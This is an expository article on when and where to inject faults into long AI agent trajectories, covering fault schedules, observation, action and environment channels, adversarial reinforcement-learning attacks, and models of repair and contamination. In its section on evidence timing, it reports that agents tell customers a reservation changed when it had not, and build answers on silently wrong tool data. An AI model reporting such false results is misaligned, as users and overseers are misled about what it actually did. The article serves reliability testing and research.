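# Choosing when and where to inject faults in long agent trajectories

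## What it means to time a fault

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Hardware and software engineers have done this for decades, and companies that run large web services do it to their own live systems, a practice called chaos engineering. Researchers now do the same to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a flight search, a database or a payment service. They make a tool call time out or a search return a wrong price, then check whether the agent recovers. Some also inject faults during training to teach the agent to recover.

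In a task with many steps, the tester must choose when to inject a fault. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite modelled on chaos engineering, defines a fault by the probability of injecting it, the change it makes to the tool's response, and whether a retry can succeed. The definition does not include the step at which the fault occurs, although the same timeout can be trivial or ruinous depending on the step.

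### The agent loop and a running example

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents usually follow, known as ReAct. The model writes out some reasoning, issues a tool call, and receives the tool's reply, called an *observation*. One cycle is a *step*, and the full sequence from the user's request to the final answer is the *trajectory*. Each observation normally stays in the context the model reads at later steps, so a wrong one can influence everything that follows.

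A *fault* is a deliberate or natural disturbance of what the agent sees, what it does or the environment it acts in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) borrows two further terms from the engineering of dependable computers. An *error* is a deviation in the system's state, such as a false belief about a price, and a *failure* occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. A fault need not cause an error, and an agent can correct an error before it becomes a failure.

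A travel-booking agent might need 20 steps to book a customer a return flight to Lisbon and three hotel nights for under €900. It looks up the fare at step 2. Over the next fifteen steps it picks a flight that leaves enough money for the hotel, compares hotels and fills in the passenger details. It looks up the fare again at step 18, pays at step 19 and sends a confirmation at step 20. The fare lookup can fail at step 2, before anything depends on it, or at step 18, when nearly all the work is done. It can also fail at step 2 and again when the agent retries.

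A failed lookup can be a *signalled fault*, which produces an explicit error such as a timeout message, or a *silent fault*, which returns a plausible but wrong result with no error message, such as €240 for a €420 fare. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected both kinds into multi-step tasks with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% overstates how often they caught the wrong value. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, use the term "silent ingestion" for the missed cases, in which the agent accepts the bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it.

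The effect of a *latent fault* on the agent's behaviour appears only some steps after the injection. The *onset delay* is the number of steps between a fault and its first visible effect. Silence and latency are separate properties. A wrong fare at step 18 is silent but takes effect almost immediately, because the agent pays at step 19. A timeout at step 2 is signalled, but it becomes latent if the agent enters a guessed fare and doesn't exceed the budget until sixteen steps later. A *recovery-time fault* occurs while the agent is still handling an earlier one, as when the retried lookup also fails.

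### Testing with faults and training with them

Testing uses faults to reveal how a fixed model behaves, whereas in training the result of each run changes the model. Most of this training uses reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to a reward more likely. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same injector can serve both purposes, but a good fault for testing may not be a good one for training. A tester can learn from a fault that defeats the agent every time, but a model in training usually cannot, because no run contains a successful response for the reward to strengthen.

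Exposure to faults during training does not always help. Wu and colleagues added random tool failures while training a travel-planning agent and concluded that these failures can noticeably degrade performance. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained an agent on injected faults, and it coped better with them. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to timing.

### Schedules, and what they do without anyone intending it

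A *fault schedule* is the rule that decides at which steps, and on which tools, faults come.

The simplest schedule injects the fault at a fixed step. In the main injection experiment of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the injector always intercepts the first tool call before it runs and swaps one argument for a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Every run gets its fault at the same place, which makes runs easy to compare but gives no information about faults elsewhere.

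Aiming at a later step is harder because the agent chooses its own path. Kraishan aimed for the middle of each task by firing one fault at the first eligible call at or after step T/2, rounded down, where T was the number of user messages in the task. The median task had five messages, but its reference solution had about seven tool calls, so this midpoint came early. The median fault fired at step 3, and 42.1% of faults fired at step 1 or 2. Faults tied to one tool reached the agent in only 71% to 74% of their trials, because in the rest the agent never called that tool after the target step. A scheduled fault's *exposure* is whether it reached the agent. Kraishan dropped the unexposed trials, which is necessary when measuring a response to the fault, but the agent's own choices then partly determine which trials remain.

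Another option is to inject the fault at one randomly drawn step per run. Step 2 of the booking task is then as likely to be drawn as step 18, and a long task gets no more faults than a short one. But only two of the twenty steps contain a price lookup, so a draw over all steps would hit one of them in a tenth of runs. A designer interested in that tool has to draw among its calls, and the number of calls is unknown until the run is over.

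Many injectors instead apply a fixed probability at every step. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested recovery software on 100 synthetic tasks with fault rates between 0 and 50%, applied to each eligible tool step. They point out that tasks with more steps are therefore more likely to meet a fault. The effect is large. If every step is eligible and the draws are independent, a task of n steps at rate p meets at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 10% a step:

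| | 5-step task | 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faults | 0.5 | 2 |
| Probability of at least one fault | 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41% | 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88% |
| Probability of at least two faults | 8% | 61% |

If agents do worse on the long tasks, the reason may be that long tasks are harder to recover in, or just that they contained more faults. To give the 5-step task the same 88% chance of at least one fault, the designer would have to raise its fault rate to about 34% per step, which would put the faults much closer together.

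The rule also confounds a fault's timing with the number of faults before it. When a fault occurs at step 18 of the booking task, the chance that the agent has already met at least one other is 1 − 0.9^17, or 83%. At step 2 it is 10%. Comparing the two groups of runs therefore mostly means comparing a second or third fault with a first one. Faults during recovery are also rare under this rule. If a retry gets a fresh draw at the same rate, the lookup at step 2 and its retry both fail in only one run in a hundred.

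A cap on the number of faults also shifts them toward the start of a run, even when the schedule states no preference for early faults. Chen and colleagues leave 60% of calls clean and allow at most five random faults per run, with no more than two in a row on the same tool. On a task of 20 calls, a run would reach the cap after 12 or 13 calls on average. If we ignore the rule about consecutive faults, the chance of a fault is 40% at call 2 and only about 5% at call 18.

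The remaining kind of schedule depends on the state of the run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an injector whose rules can depend on the phase of the work, the acting agent, or the type of call, so a user can delay only the planning agent's model call. For the booking agent, such a rule might be "fail the price lookup if the previous lookup failed". This is the direct way to produce enough recovery-time faults to be useful, since the rule injects the fault in the same situation even though the step number will vary from run to run.

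### Where the fault enters, where it shows, and when the agent notices

"Early" and "late" are ambiguous unless we specify which event they refer to. The fault enters at one step, its effect may appear at another, and the agent may notice at a third or not at all.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent working in a terminal. At step 2, its command to move into a project folder failed silently. The agent took the lack of output to mean success and began building a website in the wrong folder, and by step 6 it had committed to that course. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. Dating this failure by its first error message would make it seem late, although it was settled near the start.

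It also matters when contrary evidence reaches the agent. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline tool that reports a successful change to a reservation when the reservation has not changed. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only afterwards reads the unchanged record. In another, it reads the record first and still makes the same false claim. The fault and the wrong answer are identical, but the agent disregarded evidence it had only in the second run. In 44 *SSCBench* runs, the agent relied on a false result and the contradiction eventually became visible. The contradiction appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27, so counting all 44 as ignored evidence would misclassify 27 of them.

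A late fault also leaves few steps in which its effects can appear. After a wrong fare at step 2, the booking agent has sixteen steps before the second lookup shows €420, and even then it may attribute the difference to a price rise. If the wrong fare comes at step 18 instead, the run ends two steps later. The customer may then find the mistake on a card statement, but the test log won't record it.

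### Absolute and relative position

Step 10 of 12 and step 10 of 100 have the same *absolute position*, and the agent has roughly as much history behind it in both. Their *relative positions* are 0.83 and 0.10, and the agent has two steps left for a repair in the short task but ninety in the long one. Absolute position is the right measure for a hypothesis about crowded context, and relative position is the right measure for one about work already finished. The number of steps remaining is better than either for a hypothesis about lack of room to recover.

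Measuring delay in steps rather than as a share of the run can change the finding. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate failed runs from two multi-agent systems. The median distance from the origin of the trouble to its symptom was 18 steps in one system and 5 in the other, but the median runs were 33 and 9 steps long. As a share of the run, the distance was about 0.55 in both, though this is only a rough guide because it divides one median by another.

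Relative position can be misleading because a fault can change the length of the run. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty. A fault at step 18 of a planned 20 would then be logged at 0.23 of the run instead of 0.9. Dividing the fault's step number by the length of a fault-free run of the same task avoids this problem.

### Damage and teaching value

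The *damage* of a fault is how much it lowers the agent's probability of completing the task. Its *teaching value* is how much better the agent later performs after training with the fault than after the same amount of training without it. Testers usually look for damage, but the most damaging fault may not be the best one to train on.

A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), runs the agent several times on the same task, compares the rewards, and reinforces what the better runs did relative to the worse ones. If all runs get the same reward, there is nothing to compare. Suppose a group has eight runs, the size that Wu and colleagues use, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent recovers from a fault half the time, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. If it recovers 2% of the time, only 15% do. The figure is also 15% if it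 recovers 98% of the time, so a fault that rarely causes failure is as uninformative as one that nearly always does. Chen and colleagues found that without partial credit for unfinished tasks, 38% of their training tasks had no variation in reward.

Variation makes learning possible, but what the agent learns depends on which response succeeds. If the lookup at step 2 times out once and then works, repeating the call succeeds, and an agent can learn to retry without learning to judge when retrying is pointless. If the retry also fails, the agent has to try another source or tell the customer that it cannot confirm the fare. This is the intuitive argument for recovery-time faults, though it assumes that [some way forward remains](#).

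The question is whether agents learn more from late faults, cascading faults (which set off further faults downstream) or faults during recovery than from early ones. A late fault puts the agent in a long, cluttered context that it rarely gets to practise in, but leaves few steps for recovery. An early fault leaves more steps and affects more of the later work, but the agent may already know how to handle it. Answering the question directly would require training runs that vary only the timing of faults and keep their number and type fixed. Evidence about the damage faults cause is less direct, because it shows where agents are weak but not whether practice at that point would make them stronger.

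## What a fault can alter: observations, actions or the environment

Two faults at the same step can need different repairs. At step 18 of the booking task, the price lookup might return €240 for a €420 fare, or another customer might buy the last seat just after a correct lookup. A second lookup can correct the price error but cannot bring back the seat. The effect of timing therefore depends on the *fault channel*, which is where the fault enters: the agent's observations, its actions, or the dynamics of the environment, meaning how the environment changes and responds.

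### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical description of a task in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action affects what comes next. It consists of five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R is the reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, π, and the value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

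For the booking agent, the state includes the seats left on each flight, the true fares, the reservations made so far and the balance on the customer's card. An action is a tool call. The reward might be 1 if the agent books the whole trip for under €900 and 0 otherwise. The agent never sees the full state, only the replies to its calls. A *partially observable* MDP represents this by adding observations, o, that depend on the state.

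McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker can substitute a false value at any of them. False rewards matter mainly in training, because an agent in use normally doesn't receive any. The other three substitutions correspond to the three fault channels. A dagger marks the false value:

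| Channel | Substitution | Consequence | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | o becomes o† | The agent chooses its action from π(o†), but the state is intact | The lookup returns €240 for a €420 fare |
| Action | a becomes a† | The next state follows P(s, a†) | The booking call never reaches the airline |
| Dynamics | s becomes s†, or P becomes P† | The agent acts in a world that has changed or responds differently | Another customer buys the seat between two calls |

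The line between action and dynamics faults is partly a convention. If a booking call disappears, we can say that the action became "do nothing" or that the environment stopped responding to booking calls. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats both as changes to the transition function. The distinction is still useful for tool-using agents, because repeating the call may repair a lost action but won't help if what the agent wanted to book has been sold to someone else.

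### One attacker for every channel

McMahan and colleagues show that a single MDP, which they call a meta-MDP, can describe attacks through all of these channels. The attacker makes the decisions, and the agent's policy is a fixed part of the attacker's environment. Within each step, the attacker's state grows from s to (s, o), then (s, o, a), and finally (s, o, a, r). At each of these four moments, the attacker picks a value from a set of permitted substitutes and passes it on. If it passes on o†, the agent's next action comes from π(o†). The attacker's reward arrives at the fourth moment and is often the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Since one ordinary step takes four moments, the discount factor becomes γ^(1/4).

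To rule out a channel, we restrict the permitted set to the true value. An attacker can also pass on the true value even when it could change it, so waiting until step 18 is one of its possible policies. The optimal attack therefore determines the timing, channel and content of the faults together. If the number of possible rewards is finite, standard planning methods can find this attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For an agent with memory, however, that size includes a table of its responses to every possible history, which would be far too large to write down for a language model. The formulation also doesn't limit the number of faults, so an adversary with a budget would need to track how many it had left.

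A small experiment shows that the most persistent kind of fault need not be the most harmful. The agent had 20 moves on a 10 × 10 grid. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each move it stayed there, and lost 20 whenever it entered a lava cell. Without interference, it scored 3. The attacker could interfere only in two regions of the grid. False observations reduced the score to −100 and altered actions reduced it to −160, but changes to the agent's actual position, the most persistent kind of fault, reduced it only to 0. The attacker could move the agent straight into lava, but the agent then saw where it was and left. The ranking depends on this grid and its penalties, but the experiment shows why it matters whether the agent can see a fault's effect, as well as how long the effect lasts.

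### Training against each kind of fault

Research on robust reinforcement learning began with separate models for observations, actions and the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial MDP for observations in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary ν shows the agent a state ν(s) from a permitted set, such as the error range of a sensor. The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment continues from the true state s. They proved that the loss of value is at most a constant times the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in a permitted false one, and their training method penalises that difference.

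This suits sensor noise, which a good policy should mostly ignore. It suits the booking agent less well. That agent should act differently on fares of €240 and €420, so it needs to check the price instead.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) presents two models of action faults. In the first, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, like a sudden push against a robot. In the second, the environment receives a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā, (1 − α)a + αā, like a constant force. The lost booking call fits the first model, with "do nothing" as the replacement. Tessler and colleagues prove that the first model is a special case of an MDP with uncertain dynamics.

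In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) altered the dynamics of simulated movement tasks by training an agent together with an adversary. The adversary learns to push on parts of the body, such as a walking figure's feet, so the next state depends on both players' actions, P(s, a¹, a²). It gains whatever reward the agent loses. The two learn in turn, each with the other held fixed. The resulting agents did better on average than conventionally trained ones on four tasks, even with no adversary present. But Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success.

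None of these three models requires the adversary to choose particular steps for its faults. The observation adversary can alter every reading, the replacement action occurs at random steps, and the adversary in the movement tasks acts at every step. The models limit the size or probability of a disturbance, so their results give little direct evidence about early and late faults.

A later result suggests which steps are vulnerable to action faults. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, studied an adversary that changes actions without the agent seeing the change. Their upper bound on the damage depends on how differently the environment responds to the intended and substituted actions, not on the agent's policy. They conclude that a robust policy may not always exist and that detecting the attack may be a better aim. An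 upper bound does not show how much damage actually occurs, but the same reasoning applies to the booking task. Dropping a price lookup does not change the airline's records, whereas the customer has no flight if the payment at step 19 is dropped.

### Injecting a fault between the agent and its tools

An injector can introduce many of these faults without changing the agent's code. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a collection of recorded runs for testing whether software can diagnose faults. Its injector places interceptors between an agent and its tools, its language model, its safety checks and the other agents it delegates to. Each configuration specifies which of these boundaries to target, the task input and call index that trigger the fault, and the operation to perform. The operation may delay a response, raise an error, replace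 the content or send a request to the wrong place.

For the booking agent, a tester could specify "on the second price lookup, replace €420 with €240". This would hit the final price check whether it came at step 18 or step 25. But if the agent repeated its first lookup at step 3, the fault would fire there instead of at the final check. A call index follows the agent's use of a tool more closely than a step number does, but it doesn't identify the purpose of the call.

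AgentChaosBench contains 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones, covering five applications and ten types of fault. Each faulty run has a clean counterpart on the same input, and an automated audit compares the two to check that the fault left its expected trace. When the injector delayed a tool by about 15 seconds, the call took a median of 15.0 seconds longer. When it added the same delay between two agents, the measured time changed by anywhere from −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's own work varied so much that it could hide a correctly injected fault.

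Observation faults are easier to inject than changes to the environment. As Schott and colleagues point out, changing an observation or action only requires altering a value passed to another function, whereas changing the state or dynamics requires access to the environment. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, injects faults by changing the tool's response. The corrupted results in Kraishan's experiment also left the underlying records unchanged. Findings about when to inject these faults may not apply to faults that change the environment.

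An injector can simulate a timeout on a payment call in two ways. It can block the call and return an error, so the action is lost, or let the payment through and replace the reply with an error, so only the observation is wrong. *RetryBench* (2026), which tests how agents choose between retrying and checking, includes a third case, in which the call is still running. A retry completes the task if the original call failed, but creates a duplicate payment if that call succeeded or succeeds later. A test description such as "timeout at step 19" is therefore incomplete unless it also states what happened to the call.

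### How the channel changes the effect of timing

An agent can correct a false reading by reading again if the fault has ended. The injector that Kaynar and colleagues built has a persistence setting that controls whether the fault also affects later calls to the same tool. If the wrong fare persists, both lookups show €240 and the agent needs another source to discover the error. If the fault affects only one call, the lookup at step 18 corrects a wrong fare from step 2, but a wrong fare at step 18 remains because the agent doesn't look up the fare again.

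Schott and colleagues say that a false observation affects the rest of a trajectory only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. This holds under their simplifying assumption that the policy uses only the latest observation. A language-model agent keeps earlier observations in its context, so it might read a false fare at step 3, still make the right choice there, and then use the false fare at step 10.

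To recover from a lost action, the agent must notice that something is missing and act again. If a hotel reservation fails silently at step 8, the agent has twelve steps in which it might check, but if the flight payment fails silently at step 19, its next planned action is to send a confirmation for a flight it hasn't booked.

Checking immediately whether an action took effect may not be enough to prevent duplicates. In the test environment of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which studies duplicated actions, new posts on one social network can take three minutes to appear in its listings, so an agent that looks too soon may publish the same post twice. Some services accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested software that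 checks for an earlier effect before retrying, and found significantly fewer duplicates in every setting.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often agents repair failed calls. The researchers simulated memory errors by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen model weight, one of the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The weight stayed corrupted for the whole run, while the tools and environment worked normally. This fault changes the policy π, so it lies outside the three channels. But one of its symptoms was a malformed tool call, which resembles a lost action because the intended call does not take effect.

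On AgentDojo, a set of multi-turn tool-use tasks, the three models completed the task in 24.4%, 25.9% and 3.3% of the runs that contained malformed calls. The agent sometimes noticed that its intended change had not happened, or compared the call with the tool's required format and corrected it. No agent recovered from a runaway output, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches the length limit. This is partly because the test software ends a run when a turn contains no valid action.

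The recovery rates for malformed calls may also understate how often a healthy agent could recover, since the damaged model had to make the repair itself. Some of the runs would probably have failed even without the corruption. In a separate comparison, one of the models completed only 56% of AgentDojo tasks when uncorrupted. The damage was present from the first step to the last, so Rubey and colleagues' results cannot show whether early malformed calls are easier to repair than late ones.

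Rereading reveals a dynamics fault but doesn't remove it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies cases in which another process changes something after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. Its benchmark excludes tasks with fewer than two tool calls, because the fault needs both a check and a later use. If the seat sells before step 2, the booking agent finds a full flight and plans around it. If it sells at step 10, the agent may not find out until step 18, after choosing a hotel to match the flight. If it sells between steps 18 and 19, the agent finds out only when the airline refuses the booking, and then has to redo most of the plan. The agent at least learns from the refusal that something is wrong, whereas a payment made on a false price may go through without any error.

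## Theory: when an early fault costs more than a late one

An agent that hits a fault at step 2 of the booking task has eighteen steps left to recover, but the fault can also make those steps go wrong. A few simple models show when each effect matters more.

### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent makes a fatal error at each step with probability ε. Its chance of completing a task of T steps is then

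success = (1 − ε)^T

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, relate a language model's accuracy at one step to the length of task it can complete. They assume that the error rate ε is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The probability of completing an n-step task is then (1 − ε)^n, so an agent with a 1% error rate completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The longest task an agent can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps. At the same 1% error rate, success drops below one half at 69 steps.

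Under these assumptions, timing makes no difference. If a fault raises the error rate at a single step from 1% to 30%, success on the 20-step task is 0.99^19 × 0.7, or 58%, whether the fault comes at step 2 or step 18. Timing matters if the agent can correct mistakes, because a late fault leaves less time to correct them. It also matters if one error makes later errors more likely.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

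The second possibility has a long history in imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copy's errors can compound, because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in a compact form. Let ε be the probability that the copied policy π departs from the expert π\*, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost over T steps. Then

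J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The square arises because the first mistake may put the agent in a situation that no demonstration covers, where in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 2 of 20 can incur that cost at 19 steps, while one at step 18 can incur it at three. Summing over every step where the first mistake could occur gives roughly ε(20 + 19 + … + 1) = 210ε. At a 1% error rate that is 2.1, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step.

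This is a worst case, but such cases exist. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has to rely on its own previous prediction. With a 1% error rate in training, their formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes over 20 items.

The bound grows with T² only when every step can add to the total penalty, as when a car stays off the road, whereas the booking task either succeeds or fails. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) includes the range of the total reward, R, in the bound, which becomes proportional to RTε. For a pass-or-fail task R is 1, so a 1% error rate can lower success on 20 steps by at most about 20 percentage points. The compounding formula gives a drop of 18 points. For such tasks, the imitation result is useful for its mechanism, in which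 one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, rather than for its T² growth.

A mistake's effect on the total cost also depends on whether anyone could recover from it. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε now measures mistakes in the situations that the copied policy reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. An expert who took over after a wrong fare at step 2 could look the fare up again, but an expert who took over after payment for the wrong flight at step 19 might be unable to fix the mistake. Because u is the maximum over all steps, the bound doesn't distinguish these two cases.

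The copied policy must also have learned what the expert would do. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to brake whenever it braked a moment earlier, since that rule predicts the human driver's actions almost all the time. One mistaken touch of the brake then keeps it braking. The paper shows that if the expert's demonstrations visit every situation the copy will meet, even rarely, the extra cost is at most TCuε, where C is the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the copy visits to how often the expert does. For fixed C and u, this bound grows in proportion to T. It doesn't apply when a lookup fails for an agent trained only on clean bookings.

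Foster and colleagues also show that agents that learn only from recordings can avoid quadratic growth. Even when every step carries its own reward, the shortfall grows only linearly with task length if the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one policy for all steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. This result concerns how well a policy learns from a given number of demonstrations, and doesn't reduce the harm done by an individual mistake.

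### A model in which the agent repairs the damage

The next two models are illustrations with invented numbers, both for a task of 20 steps. In the repair model, a fault damages the task, and the agent fails unless it repairs the damage before the end. At each remaining step, the agent repairs the damage with probability r. If it doesn't, the damage becomes permanent with probability d, as when the airline stops selling the fare the agent needed.

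This is a small *absorbing Markov chain*, a process that moves between temporary states until it enters a final one and stays there. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains of this kind to recorded agent runs, with success and failure as the final states. In the repair model, the damage is still open after one step with probability q = (1 − r)(1 − d). The chance of a repair at the first remaining step is r, at the next it is rq, then rq², and so on. With n steps left, the total is

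r(1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

For r = 0.2 and d = 0.05, q is 0.76. The agent repairs 83% of faults with 18 steps left and 35% with 2 left, so the late fault does more harm. Most of the drop happens near the end, as the agent still repairs 78% with 10 steps left and 62% with 5. With these values, a tester who moved a fault from step 2 to step 10 would hardly notice a change.

In this model a later fault is never easier to repair, whatever the value of d, because an extra step can only add a chance of repair. But d determines how much timing matters. If unrepaired damage has a 50% chance of becoming permanent at each step, the repair rate is 33% with 18 steps left and 28% with 2. The extra steps add little because by then the damage has usually been repaired or become permanent.

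### A model in which the fault contaminates later steps

In the contamination model, the fault doesn't end the task directly, but it raises the error rate of every later step from 1% to 5%, and any step error ends the task. A wrong fare might do this by filling the context with comparisons and plans based on it. Sinha and colleagues found that some language models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones.

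If a fault occurs at step 2, the agent takes two steps at a 1% error rate and eighteen at 5%, so its chance of success is 0.99² × 0.95^18, or 39%. If the fault occurs at step 18, the chance is 0.99^18 × 0.95², or 75%. Without a fault it would be 82%, so the early fault lowers the chance of success by 43 percentage points and the late one by about 7.

A real fault may do both kinds of harm. The agent might correct the fare but keep the misleading comparisons in its context, so that the higher error rate outlasts the repair. If the two effects are independent, we can multiply the probabilities:

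| Fault at step | Success, repair model | Success, contamination model | Success with both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 39% | 32% |
| 10 | 78% | 54% | 42% |
| 15 | 62% | 67% | 41% |
| 18 | 35% | 75% | 27% |

Now the faults in the middle do the least harm. Someone who compared only steps 2 and 18 would find a small difference and could wrongly conclude that timing hardly matters. A slightly higher error rate also reverses the order of those two. If contamination raises the rate to 7% instead of 5%, success falls to 22% after the early fault and 25% after the late one. Which fault is worse therefore depends on whether the extra time to repair an early fault outweighs the extra exposure to contamination, for a particular agent, fault and task.

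### Shared causes

These calculations all treat the steps as independent, given the stated error and repair rates. In practice, one cause often affects many steps. If an agent fails to question a wrong fare at step 3 because it never questions fares, it will probably fail to question it at step 4 too.

Suppose that for half of all faults, the agent's probability of repair is 0.4 per step, and for the other half it is zero. The average is still 0.2. But with 18 steps left, the agent now repairs 47% of faults instead of 83%, while with 2 left it repairs 31% instead of 35%. Most of the advantage of an early fault disappears, because more time doesn't help with faults the agent can't detect.

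Differences between tasks can also look like an effect of timing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need for the task, based on success rates that the research organisation METR had measured on tasks of different lengths. He withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. The curve's parameter k equals 1 if the risk is constant and is less than 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6.

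That doesn't necessarily mean an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord had noted earlier that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling average risk even if the risk within each task is constant. If half the tasks have a 1% error rate per step and half have 10%, the average starts at 5.5% and falls to 2.5% by step 18, when 83% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. A tester who injects faults only into runs that reach step 18 would mostly be testing on easy tasks, which would make late faults look milder than they are.

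### Deadlines and checkpoints

In the repair model, the agent can attempt repairs while it carries on with its normal work, but often an agent has to stop that work to attempt a repair. If the booking task needs 20 steps and the test allows 24, the agent has four spare steps wherever the fault occurs. With the same r and d, and with repair attempts confined to those four steps, it repairs 56% of faults whether they occur at step 2 or step 18. The chance of repair then depends on how many steps are spare rather than how many remain. The limit can matter in practice. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and the annotations listed an exhausted budget as part of the failure in 18 of them.

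If an agent saves *checkpoints*, which are states it can return to, and notices a fault immediately, it loses only the work since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint after step 10, it loses less work to a fault at step 11 than to one at step 9. But if the wrong fare arrived at step 2 and the agent discovers it at step 18, the checkpoint from step 10 already contains the error.

Even a checkpoint from just before the fault may not be enough. Annotations by Wang and colleagues suggest that restoring the agent's own state to that point would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These are judgements about recorded runs, and nobody reran the agents from the restored states.

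Repair can also get harder as more work comes to depend on the fault. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that builds computer simulations step by step and checks each step before committing it. Eight faults passed the check, and the agent later repaired seven of them. The eighth, a mismatch of units, came to light only when the agent extracted the results, after nearly the whole model had been built on it. The attempted repair damaged the model and ended the run. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that r stays constant. If r falls while a silent fault goes unnoticed, an early fault can be harder to repair than a late one, even though the agent has more steps left to repair it.

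### What an experiment has to measure

An overall recovery rate cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that, among runs in which the agent made a mistake, 69.5% never recovered to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never flagged the error in its reasoning. Both figures come from language-model judges, and the mistakes were the agents' own, not injected faults. In the repair model with d = 0.05, a recovery rate of around 30% could come from an agent with r = 0.2 and two steps left (35%) or one with r = 0.03 and eighteen steps left (29%). A fault's timing would affect recovery far more for the agent with the higher r.

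To predict which faults cost more, an experiment has to estimate the following:

| Quantity | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Chance of success without the fault | Continue several times from the same saved state with no fault |
| Repair rate, r | At each step after the fault, count the share of still-damaged runs that the agent repairs |
| Rate of permanent damage, d | Count the share of still-damaged runs in which no available action can complete the task any longer |
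| Contamination | Compare error rates with and without the fault, on later steps that don't use the corrupted value |
| Spare steps | Subtract the steps that the remaining work needs from the steps the agent has left |

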